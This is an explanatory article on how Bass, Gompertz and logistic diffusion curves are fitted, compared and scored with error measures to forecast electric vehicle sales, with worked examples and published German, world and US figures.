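# Bass, Gompertz and logistic curves for forecasting electric vehicle sales: how they are compared and what the comparisons show

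## Electric vehicle sales, S-shaped curves and measures of error

A diffusion curve is a formula for how many buyers have adopted a product by each date. It is usually S-shaped when plotted against time, because adoption rises slowly at first, accelerates, then slows as fewer people are left to buy. Researchers who forecast electric vehicle sales often fit one of three such curves, the Bass, the Gompertz or the logistic, to the first years of sales in a country or the world, then extend it to forecast later decades. The forecast depends heavily on the ceiling, which is the level at which the curve flattens out (also called the saturation level or market potential), and on the inflection point, when cumulative adoption grows fastest and annual sales peak.

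In most of this literature, an electric vehicle is a passenger car that charges from the mains. Battery electric vehicles (BEVs) have no combustion engine, while plug-in hybrids (PHEVs) have both an engine and a rechargeable battery that plugs in. Hybrids without a plug (HEVs) normally count as conventional cars. Including them would greatly increase the count of electric vehicles in Japan, where HEVs made up around a third of car sales in 2025 and BEVs and PHEVs together less than 3%.

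### Why planners look a decade ahead

Substations and refineries take years to build and run for decades, so the people who plan them need to estimate how many electric cars there will be many years ahead. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that electric vehicles could use more than 1,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035 under current policies, about six times as much as in 2025. That would raise electricity demand by about 4% worldwide and by more than 10% in Europe. Electric vehicles displaced about 1.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, and the agency expects them to displace around 5 million a day in 2030.

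Governments that set targets for the fleet need to know whether they will meet them. Germany's previous government wanted 15 million BEVs on the road by 2030. Schill (2026), in *Electric mobility in Germany*, assumed three million new cars a year and a BEV share that rises in a straight line to 100% by 2035, and found that the fleet would not reach 15 million until 2034. That date depends almost entirely on the assumed path. A diffusion curve replaces the straight line with a path estimated from sales so far.

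Domarchi and Cherchi (2023) report in *Electric vehicle forecasts* that Britain's plug-in car grant supported more than 200,000 purchases at a cost of about £800 million. Evaluating such a subsidy requires a counterfactual forecast of how many of those cars would have sold without it. Domarchi and Cherchi consider accurate predictions necessary for this work, but their review found few.

### Why an S-shape

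The expectation that adoption follows an S-shaped curve predates the modern electric car. The sociologist Everett Rogers set it out in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which synthesized more than 500 studies of how new practices spread. In the best known of these, Iowa farmers took up hybrid seed corn over more than ten years, and most planted it on only part of their land at first. Rogers sorted adopters by how early they adopted. Innovators are the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early and late majorities 34% each, and laggards the last 16%. These percentages come from dividing a bell curve of adoption dates at one and two standard deviations from the average. When adoption dates are distributed this way, the running total of adopters forms an S-shaped curve.

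In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned a similar idea into a model for forecasting first purchases of consumer durables such as refrigerators and television sets. In the model, some people buy independently of earlier buyers, and others become more likely to buy as the number of owners grows. Sales rise as ownership spreads, then fall once too few non-owners remain.

Falling prices can produce an S-shaped adoption curve even if buyers do not imitate one another. This happens if each household has a price at which it would switch to an electric car, most of these prices lie near the middle of the range, and batteries get steadily cheaper. An S-shaped sales record is therefore weak evidence about why people buy, and it does not show whether sales would stay on the same curve if prices stopped falling.

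The theory does not supply the ceiling either. Placing a market in one of Rogers's categories requires an assumption about how many cars will eventually be electric. About 5% of the world's cars are electric now, and more than a third of Norway's. If every car will eventually be electric, the world is among its early adopters and Norway is well into its early majority. If only half ever are, the world has already gone through a tenth of its adopters and Norway through more than two-thirds.

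### What a forecast counts

Papers on "electric vehicle adoption" forecast several quantities. Annual sales are the new vehicles sold in a year, and cumulative sales are all sales since launch. The number of vehicles on the road is cumulative sales minus scrapped and exported vehicles, plus used imports. The sales share is electric vehicles as a percentage of all new vehicles sold in a period. Each quantity can cover BEVs alone or BEVs and PHEVs together.

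The German figures show how much they differ. The sales figures below come from Bayern Innovativ's *Double-digit reduction in CO2 emissions in transport in 2025*, and the BEV fleet figures from the European Alternative Fuels Observatory's *Germany's BEV Fleet Surpasses 2 Million Units* (2026). The PHEV fleet figures and the shares of cars on the road come from the trade site EVMagz. All three sources use data from the German motor transport authority. World cumulative sales come from EV-Volumes, a commercial database that starts in 2010, and the other world figures come from the IEA.

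| Quantity | Germany, BEVs | Germany, BEVs and PHEVs | World, BEVs and PHEVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2025 | 545,140 | 856,540 | over 20 million |
| Sales share in 2025 | 19.1% | 30.0% | 25% |
| Vehicles on the road, end of 2025 | 2,034,260 | 3,157,218 | below 85 million |
| Share of all cars on the road | 4.1% | 6.4% | about 5% |
| Cumulative sales to end of 2025 | – | about 4.4 million | about 82 million |

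Including plug-in hybrids raises the electric share of German car sales by more than half. The effect is similar worldwide. Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, counts 12.7 million battery-electric cars among just under 80 million new cars sold, or about 16%, while the IEA's figure for battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids together is 25%.

The gap between sales share and fleet share is even wider, because cars last a long time. About 97% of new cars in Norway in 2025 were electric, but most cars on Norwegian roads were not, according to the IEA. In China, electric cars made up almost 55% of sales and around 13% of the fleet.

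Cumulative sales are often used as a proxy for the number of electric vehicles on the road, because few are old enough to scrap. This works well enough for the world, where the published figures are too rough to show a difference, but not for Germany, where cumulative sales exceed the fleet by about 40%. Different definitions in a private database and the official register may explain part of that gap, but the register alone also shows cars leaving the fleet. Germans registered 545,140 new BEVs in 2025, but the BEV fleet grew by only 382,617. The PHEV fleet grew by roughly 156,000, half the number of new PHEV registrations. Most of the missing cars were probably exported, since scrapping can hardly account for so many young cars. Indicata's *Electric vehicle subsidies in Germany* (2026) describes the country as a major hub for used-car exports, with large flows to Denmark, Austria, Poland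 and France.

Exports can also inflate sales figures in the importing countries. Some Chinese dealers register a new car and immediately resell it as a "zero-mileage" used car, sometimes abroad, where it may be counted a second time. The IEA estimates that such cars made up roughly 4% of China's electric sales in 2025.

Replacement purchases cause a more serious problem. The Bass model describes first purchases, so a household that buys an electric car in 2016 and another in 2025 is one adopter but adds two to cumulative sales. The difference is small in the early years, but replacements eventually make up most sales, as they do in the ordinary car market. Germany has about 50 million cars and has registered between 2.4 and 3.6 million new ones a year since 2018, most of them to replace older cars. As a market matures, first purchases fall to zero, while annual sales settle at the replacement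 rate and cumulative sales keep rising indefinitely.

The ceiling and the inflection point mean different things for different series. The fleet has a natural limit near the total number of cars, and the sales share has one at 100%. Cumulative sales have no limit because replacement purchases keep adding to them, so a ceiling fitted to them makes sense only while replacements are few. The inflection point marks the peak of annual sales on a curve of cumulative first purchases, but on a curve fitted to the sales share it marks the year in which the share rises fastest, and sales may keep growing long afterwards.

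### The market in late 2026

World electric vehicle sales passed 20 million in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. Another IEA page gives 21 million, and EV-Volumes gives about 21.6 million. A forecast for 2025 could therefore match one count exactly and be several percent off another.

By then, annual sales had grown by about 3.5 million in each of the previous five years, so percentage growth was falling. Every S-shaped curve has a period of roughly equal yearly increases some years before its inflection point, but subsidies and price cuts can also produce one.

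Electric car sales were slightly lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). Their share of all car sales still rose slightly, to 24%, because total car sales fell by around 5%. Someone forecasting sales would therefore have drawn the opposite lesson from someone forecasting the sales share.

By autumn sales were rising again. AsiaOne's *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence showing sales of 2.09 million BEVs and PHEVs in October, up 8% from a year earlier, and 17.5 million since January, up 5%. October sales fell 12% in China but rose 36% in Europe and 85% in the world outside China, Europe and North America. The IEA expects growth of around 10% for the whole year and a sales share of 29%. If its count and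 Benchmark's are roughly comparable, sales in November and December would have to run well above October's pace to reach that growth.

National figures fluctuate much more than the world total. BEVs took 18.4% of the German market in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 after the government abruptly ended its purchase subsidy, and 19.1% in 2025. American sales in the last quarter of 2025, just after federal tax credits expired, were 45% lower than a year earlier. New Zealand's fell by 70% in 2024 when its discount scheme ended. A curve that depends only on time smooths over these breaks, and its fitted ceiling and inflection point can change considerably depending on whether the data end before or after one.

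### Measures of error

Four measures of error recur in comparisons of the curves, and a small invented example can show how they behave. Suppose cumulative sales over five years are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 110 thousand, and a fitted curve with three parameters gives 14, 22, 38, 68 and 112 thousand. The absolute errors, in thousands, are 4, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 32.

R-squared compares those squared misses with the squared distances of the data from their own average, here 50. The distances add up to 6,600:

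$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{32}{6600} = 0.995$$

An R-squared of 1 is a perfect fit, but almost any rising line gets a high value on a series that can only rise. The best straight line through these five points reaches 0.947, although it puts first-year sales at zero and misses the acceleration. Differences in the third decimal place of R-squared on cumulative data are therefore weak evidence of which curve has the right shape.

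The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, in the units of the data:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{32/5} = 2.5 \text{ thousand vehicles}$$

RMSE squares the errors, which gives large ones extra weight, and in a growing market these tend to fall in the latest years. RMSE also grows with the size of the market, so an RMSE for Germany and one for the world are not comparable.

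The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) avoids that by dividing each miss by the true value before averaging:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{40 + 10 + 5 + 2.9 + 1.8}{5} = 11.9\%$$

Two-thirds of this total comes from the first year, when sales were tiny, so some researchers drop the earliest years before calculating it. MAPE also penalises steep curves more than flat ones, because a forecast can be too high by any percentage but too low by at most 100%.

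The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges a curve for its parameters. With $n$ data points, $k$ parameters and normally distributed errors it is, up to a constant,

$$\text{AIC} = n \ln(32/n) + 2k = 5 \ln 6.4 + 6 = 15.3$$

A lower AIC is better, but only differences in AIC between curves fitted to the same data are meaningful. Suppose a curve with a fourth parameter cut the sum of squared errors from 32 to 25. Its AIC would be 16.0, still higher than the simpler curve's. The extra parameter would lower the AIC only if it brought the sum below about 21.

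As calculated here, all four describe in-sample fit, how closely a curve follows the data used to estimate it. Measuring forecast accuracy requires data that were not used to fit the curve. The researcher chooses a forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecast may use, fits the curve to the data up to that date and compares its extension with later sales. This is called a hindcast when the later sales are already known. A curve with good in-sample fit can still produce a poor hindcast, because two curves can nearly coincide in the early years and diverge only near an inflection point that lies beyond the fitted data.

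The percentage error also depends on whether it is calculated on cumulative or new sales. Suppose the curve in the example gives a cumulative total of 176 thousand for the sixth year and the true total is 160 thousand. The error in the total is 10%. But 110 thousand of those vehicles had already been sold at the forecast origin, so the forecast implied 66 thousand new sales when there were 50 thousand, an error of 32%. Real data show the same effect. Cumulative sales were about 82 million at the end of 2025, so a forecaster who knew the total a year earlier and overestimated 2025 sales by 10% would have overestimated the new total by less than 3%.

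## The equations of the three curves and where they part

Each of the three curves is easiest to write as a fraction of its ceiling. Let $M$ be the ceiling and $F(t)$ the fraction reached at time $t$, so that $M F(t)$ buyers have adopted. Annual sales are roughly $M\,dF/dt$, as long as nearly all of them are first purchases. The curves differ in how the slope $dF/dt$ depends on $F$. In the early years, they are easiest to tell apart by their relative growth, $(dF/dt)/F$, which is the growth of adoption as a proportion of its current level.

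### The logistic curve

Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian professor of analysis, used the logistic curve in 1845 to describe the growth of his country's population. According to *Why logistic (sigmoid) ogive and not autocatalytic curve?*, he reasoned that small populations multiply geometrically because resources exceed demand. In the equation, the factor $1-F$ slows this growth as the ceiling comes nearer:

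$$\frac{dF}{dt} = rF(1-F), \qquad F(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $r$ is the relative growth rate when adoption is close to zero, and $t_0$ is the date of the inflection point. The product $F(1-F)$ is largest when $F$ is one half, so the inflection point lies at 50% of the ceiling. At that point, adoption rises at a rate of $r/4$ of the ceiling per year. The curve is symmetric about the inflection point, so adoption takes as long to climb from 10% to 50% of the ceiling as from 50% to 90%.

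Applied to a product, the logistic equation describes contagion. Adopters meet people who have not adopted, and some of those people then adopt. Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections and call it the SI model, as *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) points out. Nobody adopts unless somebody already has, so a logistic curve has no launch date and gets closer to zero further back in time without ever reaching it.

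### The Gompertz curve

In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz proposed a law for how death rates rise with age, and insurers quickly took it up. Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, trace what happened to it afterwards. From the 1920s, forecasters applied the cumulative form of the law to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for automobiles. Its equation replaces the logistic's $1-F$ with a logarithm:

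$$\frac{dF}{dt} = cF\ln\frac{1}{F}, \qquad F(t) = e^{-e^{-c(t-t_0)}}$$

In the Gompertz curve, $t_0$ is again the date of the inflection point, which is now at $1/e$, or 36.8%, of the ceiling. Nearly two-thirds of all adoption is therefore still to come when annual sales peak. The curve approaches the ceiling slowly, taking 2.7 times as long to climb from the inflection point to 90% of the ceiling as it took to climb from 10% to the inflection point.

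The constant $c$ sets how fast the Gompertz curve rises, but it is not directly comparable with the logistic's $r$. At its fastest, a Gompertz curve rises by $c/e$ of the ceiling a year, about $0.37c$, against $0.25r$ for a logistic. The meaning of $c$ is clearer in another form of the equation, which *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* uses for epidemics. In that form, relative growth decays exponentially at rate $c$, so it falls by the same percentage every year.

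### The Bass curve

Unlike the logistic, the Bass curve can start from zero owners. Bass (1969) tested it on sales of eleven consumer durables, but the equation itself was not entirely new. *Social heterogeneities in classical new product diffusion* describes it as a combination of two earlier models, Fourt and Woodlock's of innovation and Mansfield's of imitation. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2005), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, find the same equation in a statistics paper of 1959 and a sociology book of 1964. With time counted from launch, it is:

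$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p+qF)(1-F), \qquad F(t) = \frac{p\left(1-e^{-(p+q)t}\right)}{p+q\,e^{-(p+q)t}}$$

The factor $p+qF$ is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so. With $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$, which are typical values for consumer products, non-adopters buy at a rate of 3% a year at launch. Once half of the eventual buyers have adopted, the rate for the rest is 22% a year, and it approaches 41% as adoption nears its ceiling.

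Multiplying out the right-hand side gives $p+(q-p)F-qF^2$, which is largest at

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{p}{q}\right)$$

For the values above, the inflection point is at 46% of the ceiling. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the time of peak sales as $\ln(q/p)/(p+q)$, which here is 6.2 years after launch. If $p$ is at least as large as $q$, sales decline from the first day.

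*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, calls the Bass model an evolution of the logistic equation, and a short substitution shows how close the two are. Let $G = F + p/q$. Adding a constant leaves the slope unchanged, so

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = q\left(F+\frac{p}{q}\right)(1-F) = (p+q)\,G\left(1-\frac{G}{1+p/q}\right)$$

This is a logistic equation with growth rate $p+q$ and ceiling $1+p/q$. A Bass curve is therefore this logistic curve shifted down by $p/q$ and starting at launch, where it crosses zero. With $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$, the shift is 8% of the Bass ceiling. With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.4$, it is 0.25%, and the two curves look the same on a chart of the whole S-curve.

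Electric vehicle forecasters seldom have data for the whole S-curve. When adoption is only about 1% of the ceiling, a shift of even half a percentage point changes the early growth rate a lot.

### One pair of observations, several forecasts

Suppose a forecaster knows a market's ceiling, and the market stood at 1% of it in year 0 and 5% in year 5. About 5% of the world's cars are electric, so the fleet is near the second point if every car will eventually be electric.

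On a logistic curve, the odds $F/(1-F)$ grow by the same factor every five years. They rose from 1:99 to 5:95 in the first five years, a factor of 5.21, so in year 10 they reach 0.27 and adoption is 22% of the ceiling. On a Gompertz curve, $\ln(1/F)$ shrinks by the same proportion every five years. It fell from 4.61 to 3.00, or to 0.65 times its earlier value, so in year 10 it is 1.95 and adoption is 14% of the ceiling.

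The Bass curve needs one more piece of information, because two observations cannot determine $p$, $q$ and the launch date together. The table therefore gives two versions, with the launch ten years and three years before year 0.

| Curve | Year 3 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Inflection point | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.6% | 22% | 59% | 88% | year 14 | year 21 |
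| Bass, launch in year −10 | 2.7% | 21% | 57% | 87% | year 14 | year 21 |
| Bass, launch in year −3 | 2.9% | 15% | 37% | 64% | year 17 | year 27 |
| Gompertz | 2.8% | 14% | 28% | 44% | year 18 | year 44 |

The four curves lie within a quarter of a percentage point of each other in year 3, between the two observations, but by year 20 the highest and lowest are 44 percentage points apart. Annual sales peak at 8.3% of the ceiling on the logistic and 3.2% on the Gompertz, a large difference when planning a battery factory.

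The two Bass rows show that the Bass and logistic curves coincide only when $p/q$ is small compared with the first observation. With the early launch, $p/q$ is 0.04%, far below the first observation, and the forecasts match the logistic's to within two points. With the late launch, $p/q$ is 1.1%, which is tiny compared with the ceiling but as large as the first observation. Part of the early growth then comes from $p$ and does not compound, so $q$ is lower and later growth is slower.

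The launch date is a matter of judgement for a product like the electric car, which sold in very small numbers for years. Muller and Peres note in *Innovation Diffusion* that the Bass model assumes buyers influence each other from the start, while sales of real products often stay low for longer before they take off.

The logistic and Gompertz curves diverge because their relative growth rates fall at different speeds. The logistic rate is $r(1-F)$, which in the example falls only from 33% to 31% a year between year 0 and year 5. The Gompertz rate is $c\ln(1/F)$, which falls from 40% to 26% over the same five years. Although both curves pass through the same points, the logistic is growing faster in year 5.

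The curves also differ before the first observation. The relative growth rate of a Gompertz curve keeps rising the further back one goes. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, which applies growth curves to tumours, caps the growth rate because the experiments do not show this rise. In the example, the logistic curve puts adoption ten years before year 0 at 0.04% of the ceiling, and the Gompertz curve puts it at 0.002%. With a ceiling of 50 million cars, about the size of the German fleet, these shares are 19,000 and 900 cars. Old sales records can therefore help to choose between the curves, although a few government fleets or one popular model could easily account for numbers that small.

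Recent world figures look more like a Gompertz curve in this respect. On EV-Volumes' count, cumulative sales grew by 36% in 2025. With annual sales rising by about 3.5 million a year, cumulative sales had grown by about 43% in 2024 and 53% in 2023. A logistic curve with a ceiling near the size of the whole car fleet would have kept relative growth almost constant at such low levels of adoption. But relative growth also slows early on a Bass curve with a late launch, and it would do so in any market where governments were withdrawing subsidies.

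Franses (1994), in *A Method to Select Between Gompertz and Logistic Trend Curves*, turned this difference into a statistical test that does not require a known ceiling. The method calculates the yearly change in the logarithm of the series, then takes the logarithm of that change. The result is a straight line sloping down for a Gompertz curve, while for a logistic curve it is flat at first and bends downwards later. Franses regresses this result on time and time squared, and a significant coefficient on the squared term is evidence against the Gompertz curve.

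The test favoured the logistic curve for tractors in Spain, with a t-ratio of −3.74, and the Gompertz curve for the number of cars in the Netherlands, with an insignificant t-ratio of 1.03. Franses, in *The Gompertz Curve*, also estimated a ceiling of about 6.2 million cars for the Dutch series, which covers 1965 to 1989. The data ran from 21% to 87% of that ceiling, so they covered most of the S-curve.

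The test is harder to apply to an electric vehicle series that has reached only 5%. The logistic line has not begun to bend that early, so the squared term will probably be insignificant whichever curve is right, and the test will favour the Gompertz by default. The slope of the line is more informative at that stage, because a flat line suggests a logistic and a falling one suggests a Gompertz, or a Bass with a sizeable $p$. The next section covers how precisely that slope can be estimated from a few years of noisy data.

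### Families that contain these curves

The forecaster does not have to pick one of the three shapes in advance. The Richards curve, also known as the generalised logistic, has an extra parameter $\beta$ that sets the shape:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{k}{\beta}F\left(1-F^{\beta}\right)$$

The Richards curve is the logistic when $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $(1-F^\beta)/\beta$ approaches $\ln(1/F)$ and the curve becomes a Gompertz. The inflection point lies at $(1+\beta)^{-1/\beta}$ of the ceiling, which is 44% for $\beta = 0.5$ and 58% for $\beta = 2$. Biologists also use the Richards family because its inflection point can vary. *A general Richards family growth curve fit in European livestock* has an equivalent parameter for the proportion of adult weight at which an animal grows fastest.

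The Richards curve's flexibility is a drawback when the data stop early. The curve can pass exactly through the two observations in the example with any value of $\beta$, so they cannot be used to determine which value is right. Its forecast for year 20 is close to the Gompertz's 44% when $\beta$ is near zero, 70% when $\beta$ is 0.5, 88% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 2.

A second family contains the Bass curve. Bemmaor (1994), in *Modelling the Diffusion of New Durable Goods*, starts from individual buyers whose chance of having bought by time $t$ is

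$$\left(1-e^{-bt}\right)e^{-\eta e^{-bt}}$$

Statisticians call this the shifted Gompertz distribution. The number $\eta$ differs from buyer to buyer, and people with a high $\eta$ tend to buy late. Suppose it follows a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities, with shape $\alpha$ and scale $s$. Averaging over all buyers then gives the gamma/shifted Gompertz curve:

$$F(t) = \frac{1-e^{-bt}}{\left(1+s\,e^{-bt}\right)^{\alpha}}$$

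Setting $\alpha = 1$, $b = p+q$ and $s = q/p$, then multiplying top and bottom by $p$, gives the Bass solution. Larger values of $\alpha$ lengthen the tail of late adopters. If $\alpha$ goes to infinity while the average $\eta$ stays fixed, all buyers become alike and the curve becomes a shifted Gompertz. When $\eta$ is large, this is almost the ordinary Gompertz curve, because the factor $1-e^{-bt}$ is already close to one by the time adoption becomes noticeable. Changing $\alpha$ therefore has much the same effect as changing the shape parameter of the Richards curve. It moves the forecast between a near-logistic and a near-Gompertz curve.

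*The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* (2002) compared this larger family with the Bass model on simulated data and 12 real adoption series. The larger family, which was used to generate the simulated data, forecast those data better up to three periods ahead. On the real series it was better one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster than the Bass model's at two and three periods. Electric vehicle forecasts usually cover a decade or more, much longer than these tests, so the results on the real series give little reason to use the extra parameter in such forecasts.

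### Innovators, imitators and varied buyers

Many researchers prefer the Bass curve because it includes an account of why people buy. The parameter $p$ measures adoption that does not depend on earlier buyers, such as adoption in response to advertising, and $q$ measures imitation. If this account is correct, the parameters describe lasting features of a market, so a forecaster has some reason to use them for later years or to borrow them from a similar product. The logistic curve includes only imitation, and the Gompertz curve, as forecasters usually write it, includes no account of why people buy.

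The Bass equation does not support dividing adopters into innovators and imitators, though Langrené and colleagues, like many earlier writers, do so. The division appears to follow from the equation because multiplying it out gives $p(1-F)$ plus $qF(1-F)$, which look like the purchases of each group.

Van den Bulte and Joshi explain why this reading is wrong. Both terms contain the same $1-F$, the share of the whole population that has not yet adopted, whereas two separate groups would each run out of non-adopters at its own pace. In the Bass model, everyone who has not yet bought is subject to the same rate, $p+qF$, and after the first instant every purchase reflects both parts of it. The model still gives the relative weight of the two influences. With $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$, the independent part, $p$, makes up 44% of the rate when a tenth of the population has adopted and 14% when half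 has.

A market that really had two groups of buyers could behave quite differently. Van den Bulte and Joshi work out a case in which a quarter of buyers act independently and the rest only imitate. The independent buyers make most of the purchases at the start. Their share of new purchases later falls, but it begins to rise again once 63% of the market has adopted, because by then the imitators are running out faster. In other cases, sales dip between the early and the later buyers.

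Van den Bulte and Joshi's two-group model fitted 33 data series better than the Bass and gamma/shifted Gompertz models did. It also has more parameters to fit with. Van den Bulte and Joshi do not present the result as proof of the mechanism, because total sales data are rarely enough to identify a cause.

Bemmaor's derivation is a more serious challenge to reading $q$ as imitation, because it produces the exact Bass curve from buyers whose chance of buying doesn't depend on how many others have bought. In this derivation, a high $q$ relative to $p$ means that buyers differ widely in how ready they are to buy. No amount of sales data could distinguish this from imitation, since both explanations predict the same sales in every year.

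However, the alternative needs more than variety among buyers. If each buyer had a constant yearly chance of adopting, the keenest would buy first and the average rate among those left would fall, whereas it rises in a Bass curve with a positive $q$. In Bemmaor's model, each individual's rate of buying rises over time from $be^{-\eta}$ towards $b$, and something has to cause that rise. For electric cars, cheaper batteries, longer ranges and more chargers are obvious candidates.

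Only evidence from outside the curve could separate the two accounts. *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion* (Van den Bulte and Stremersch, 2003) compared estimates of $q/p$ across products and countries and found higher ratios for products with competing technical standards, as one would expect if people wait to see what others choose. Muller and Peres report that the same research found a stronger apparent word-of-mouth effect in countries with more unequal incomes. The varied-buyers account also predicts this, because unequal incomes spread out the dates at which people can afford a product as its price falls. Both mechanisms probably operate in most markets, and $q$ reflects some of each.

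The dispute over what $q$ means doesn't affect forecasts that only extend the curve, because the equation is the same under either account. For that purpose, the Bass curve should be judged by how well it forecasts, like the others. But the two accounts imply different effects from a government subsidy. If $q$ measures imitation, each subsidised buyer persuades others to buy, and Muller and Peres conclude that subsidising a product's first adopters can be profitable for its seller. If $q$ instead reflects differences among buyers and falling prices, a subsidy mostly brings purchases forward. This is one reason to include prices directly in the equation, as the generalized Bass model does.

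## How well a few years of sales pin down a curve

A forecaster has to estimate the parameters of a Bass, logistic or Gompertz curve from the sales recorded so far. Fitting the curve means finding the parameter values that bring it closest to the data. The forecaster has to decide which sales series to use, whether to estimate the ceiling or assume one, and how to measure closeness.

### Choosing a series and a ceiling

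Annual and cumulative sales contain the same information, but the usual formulas for standard errors make estimates from cumulative sales look more precise than they are. The formulas assume that errors in different years are unrelated, which isn't true of cumulative totals. If a strike cuts one year's sales by 20,000, the annual series has a single low point, but in the cumulative series every later total is also 20,000 lower.

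Cumulative data have the advantage of being smoother. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted logistic curves to home solar installations, then repeated the fits with more and more of the latest months removed. The ceilings estimated from cumulative data were steadier than those estimated from new installations, but they approached their final value more slowly. The estimates stabilized only after new installations had peaked.

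Fixing the ceiling in advance makes the rest of the work easy. If $F$ is adoption as a fraction of an assumed ceiling, simple transformations turn the logistic and the Gompertz curve into straight lines:

$$\ln\frac{F}{1-F} = r(t-t_0), \qquad -\ln\ln\frac{1}{F} = c(t-t_0)$$

An ordinary regression then gives the slope and the date of the inflection point. If the ceiling is unknown, the forecaster can repeat the regression for many possible ceilings and keep the ceiling that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Wagenvoort (2026) fits logistic curves this way in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*.

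### Three ways to estimate the parameters

Bass himself used linear regression. If $N$ is cumulative sales at the start of a year, the Bass equation gives that year's sales as approximately

$$pM + (q-p)N - \frac{q}{M}N^2$$

This is a parabola in $N$, so the forecaster can regress annual sales on $N$ and $N^2$ and use the three coefficients to calculate $p$, $q$ and $M$. The ceiling, $M$, is the value of $N$ at which the parabola returns to zero.

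*The choice of Bass model coefficients to forecast diffusion for innovative products* (Massiani and Gohs, 2015) fits a Bass curve to German registrations of electric cars up to 2013. The regression gave annual registrations of $53 + 1.249N - 0.0000441N^2$, where $N$ is cumulative registrations, with an R-squared of 0.96. Annual registrations fall to zero when $N$ reaches about 28,400, which is the curve's ceiling. Monthly data up to September 2014 gave a ceiling of 41,236. In 2025 alone, Germans registered more than thirteen times that many battery electric cars.

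The regression can also fail to give a ceiling. For German hybrids, the parabola fitted to the annual data curved upwards and never came back to zero. The monthly data gave a ceiling of 249,452 but a negative $p$, which has no meaning in the Bass model.

Another weakness is that the regression treats cumulative sales as constant within each period. Massiani and Gohs obtained a $q$ of 1.25 from the annual data and 0.86 from the monthly data, after multiplying the monthly value by twelve. Most of this gap comes from the length of the period, since the two values imply almost the same early growth. In the annual regression, early cumulative registrations grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, a continuous rate of $\ln 2.25$, or 0.81. In the monthly regression, they grow by about 7.1% a month, a continuous rate of 0.82 a year.

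Nonlinear least squares avoids this problem by using the exact solution of the Bass equation. It finds the $p$, $q$ and $M$ that minimise the sum of squared differences between each year's sales and $M[F(t)-F(t-1)]$, the amount the curve rises in that year. Researchers can apply the same method to cumulative sales, or to logistic and Gompertz curves. Langrené and colleagues describe it as the preferred standard for many researchers.

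The search has to start from initial guesses. Different guesses can lead to different answers, or the search may not converge. Some researchers take the guesses from a linear regression. Others use genetic algorithms or simulated annealing, which try more combinations of parameters before settling on one.

Maximum likelihood treats each buyer's purchase date as a random draw from the diffusion curve and picks the parameters that make the recorded sales most probable. In its basic form, it allows for only one source of error, the chance timing of individual purchases. If 100,000 people buy independently in a year, chance moves the total by only about 0.3%, whereas recessions and subsidy changes move it by tens of percent. Standard errors from this method are therefore likely to be much too small.

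Standard errors from the other two methods, linear regression and nonlinear least squares, are also unreliable. In *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, Boswijk and Franses (2005) found in simulations that both methods seriously overstate the precision of the estimates. They also showed that the t-statistics of Bass parameters (each estimate divided by its standard error) do not follow the usual t-distribution, even approximately. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the usual rule that a t-statistic above about 2 is evidence that a parameter differs from zero. Boswijk and Franses proposed a version of the model with an extra variable and with errors whose size changes over time. It forecast 12 series on the spread of compact discs more accurately than the two standard versions.

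### Why cumulative data give a high R-squared

Almost any rising curve fitted to cumulative sales has a high R-squared, because its errors are small compared with the rise from almost nothing to the latest total.

*Exploring associations between micro-level models of innovation diffusion and emerging macro-level adoption* (2012) simulated individuals adopting a product under the influence of their contacts in a network, using 360 adoption histories from a range of settings. The simulations did not use the Bass equation, but Bass curves fitted to the results had an R-squared above 0.98 in every case. A high R-squared is therefore poor evidence that the Bass equation describes how people came to adopt.

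Sales of American hybrids show how little can be learned about the ceiling from R-squared. McManus and Senter (2009), in *Market Models for Predicting PHEV Adoption and Diffusion*, a University of Michigan report for the US Department of Energy, fitted all three curves to cumulative hybrid sales up to 2008, using nonlinear regression and estimating the ceilings from the data.

| Curve | Adjusted R-squared | Ceiling | t-statistic of ceiling | Share of ceiling reached by 2008 |
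|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bass | 0.9996 | 1.92 million | 21.1 | 69% |
| Logistic | 0.9997 | 1.88 million | 27.5 | 70% |
| Gompertz | 0.9988 | 4.39 million | 4.1 | 30% |

Adjusted R-squared is R-squared with a penalty for the number of parameters. Its values for the three curves differ by less than 0.001, but the Gompertz ceiling is more than twice either of the others. A generalized Bass model that included prices and fuel costs gave a ceiling of 1.83 million, close to the simple Bass curve's.

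The printed R-squared values appear to have been calculated using the data's distance from zero instead of from their average, which makes them slightly higher. When recalculated from the average, the adjusted values are 0.9995 for the logistic and 0.9981 for the Gompertz, so both fits still look almost perfect.

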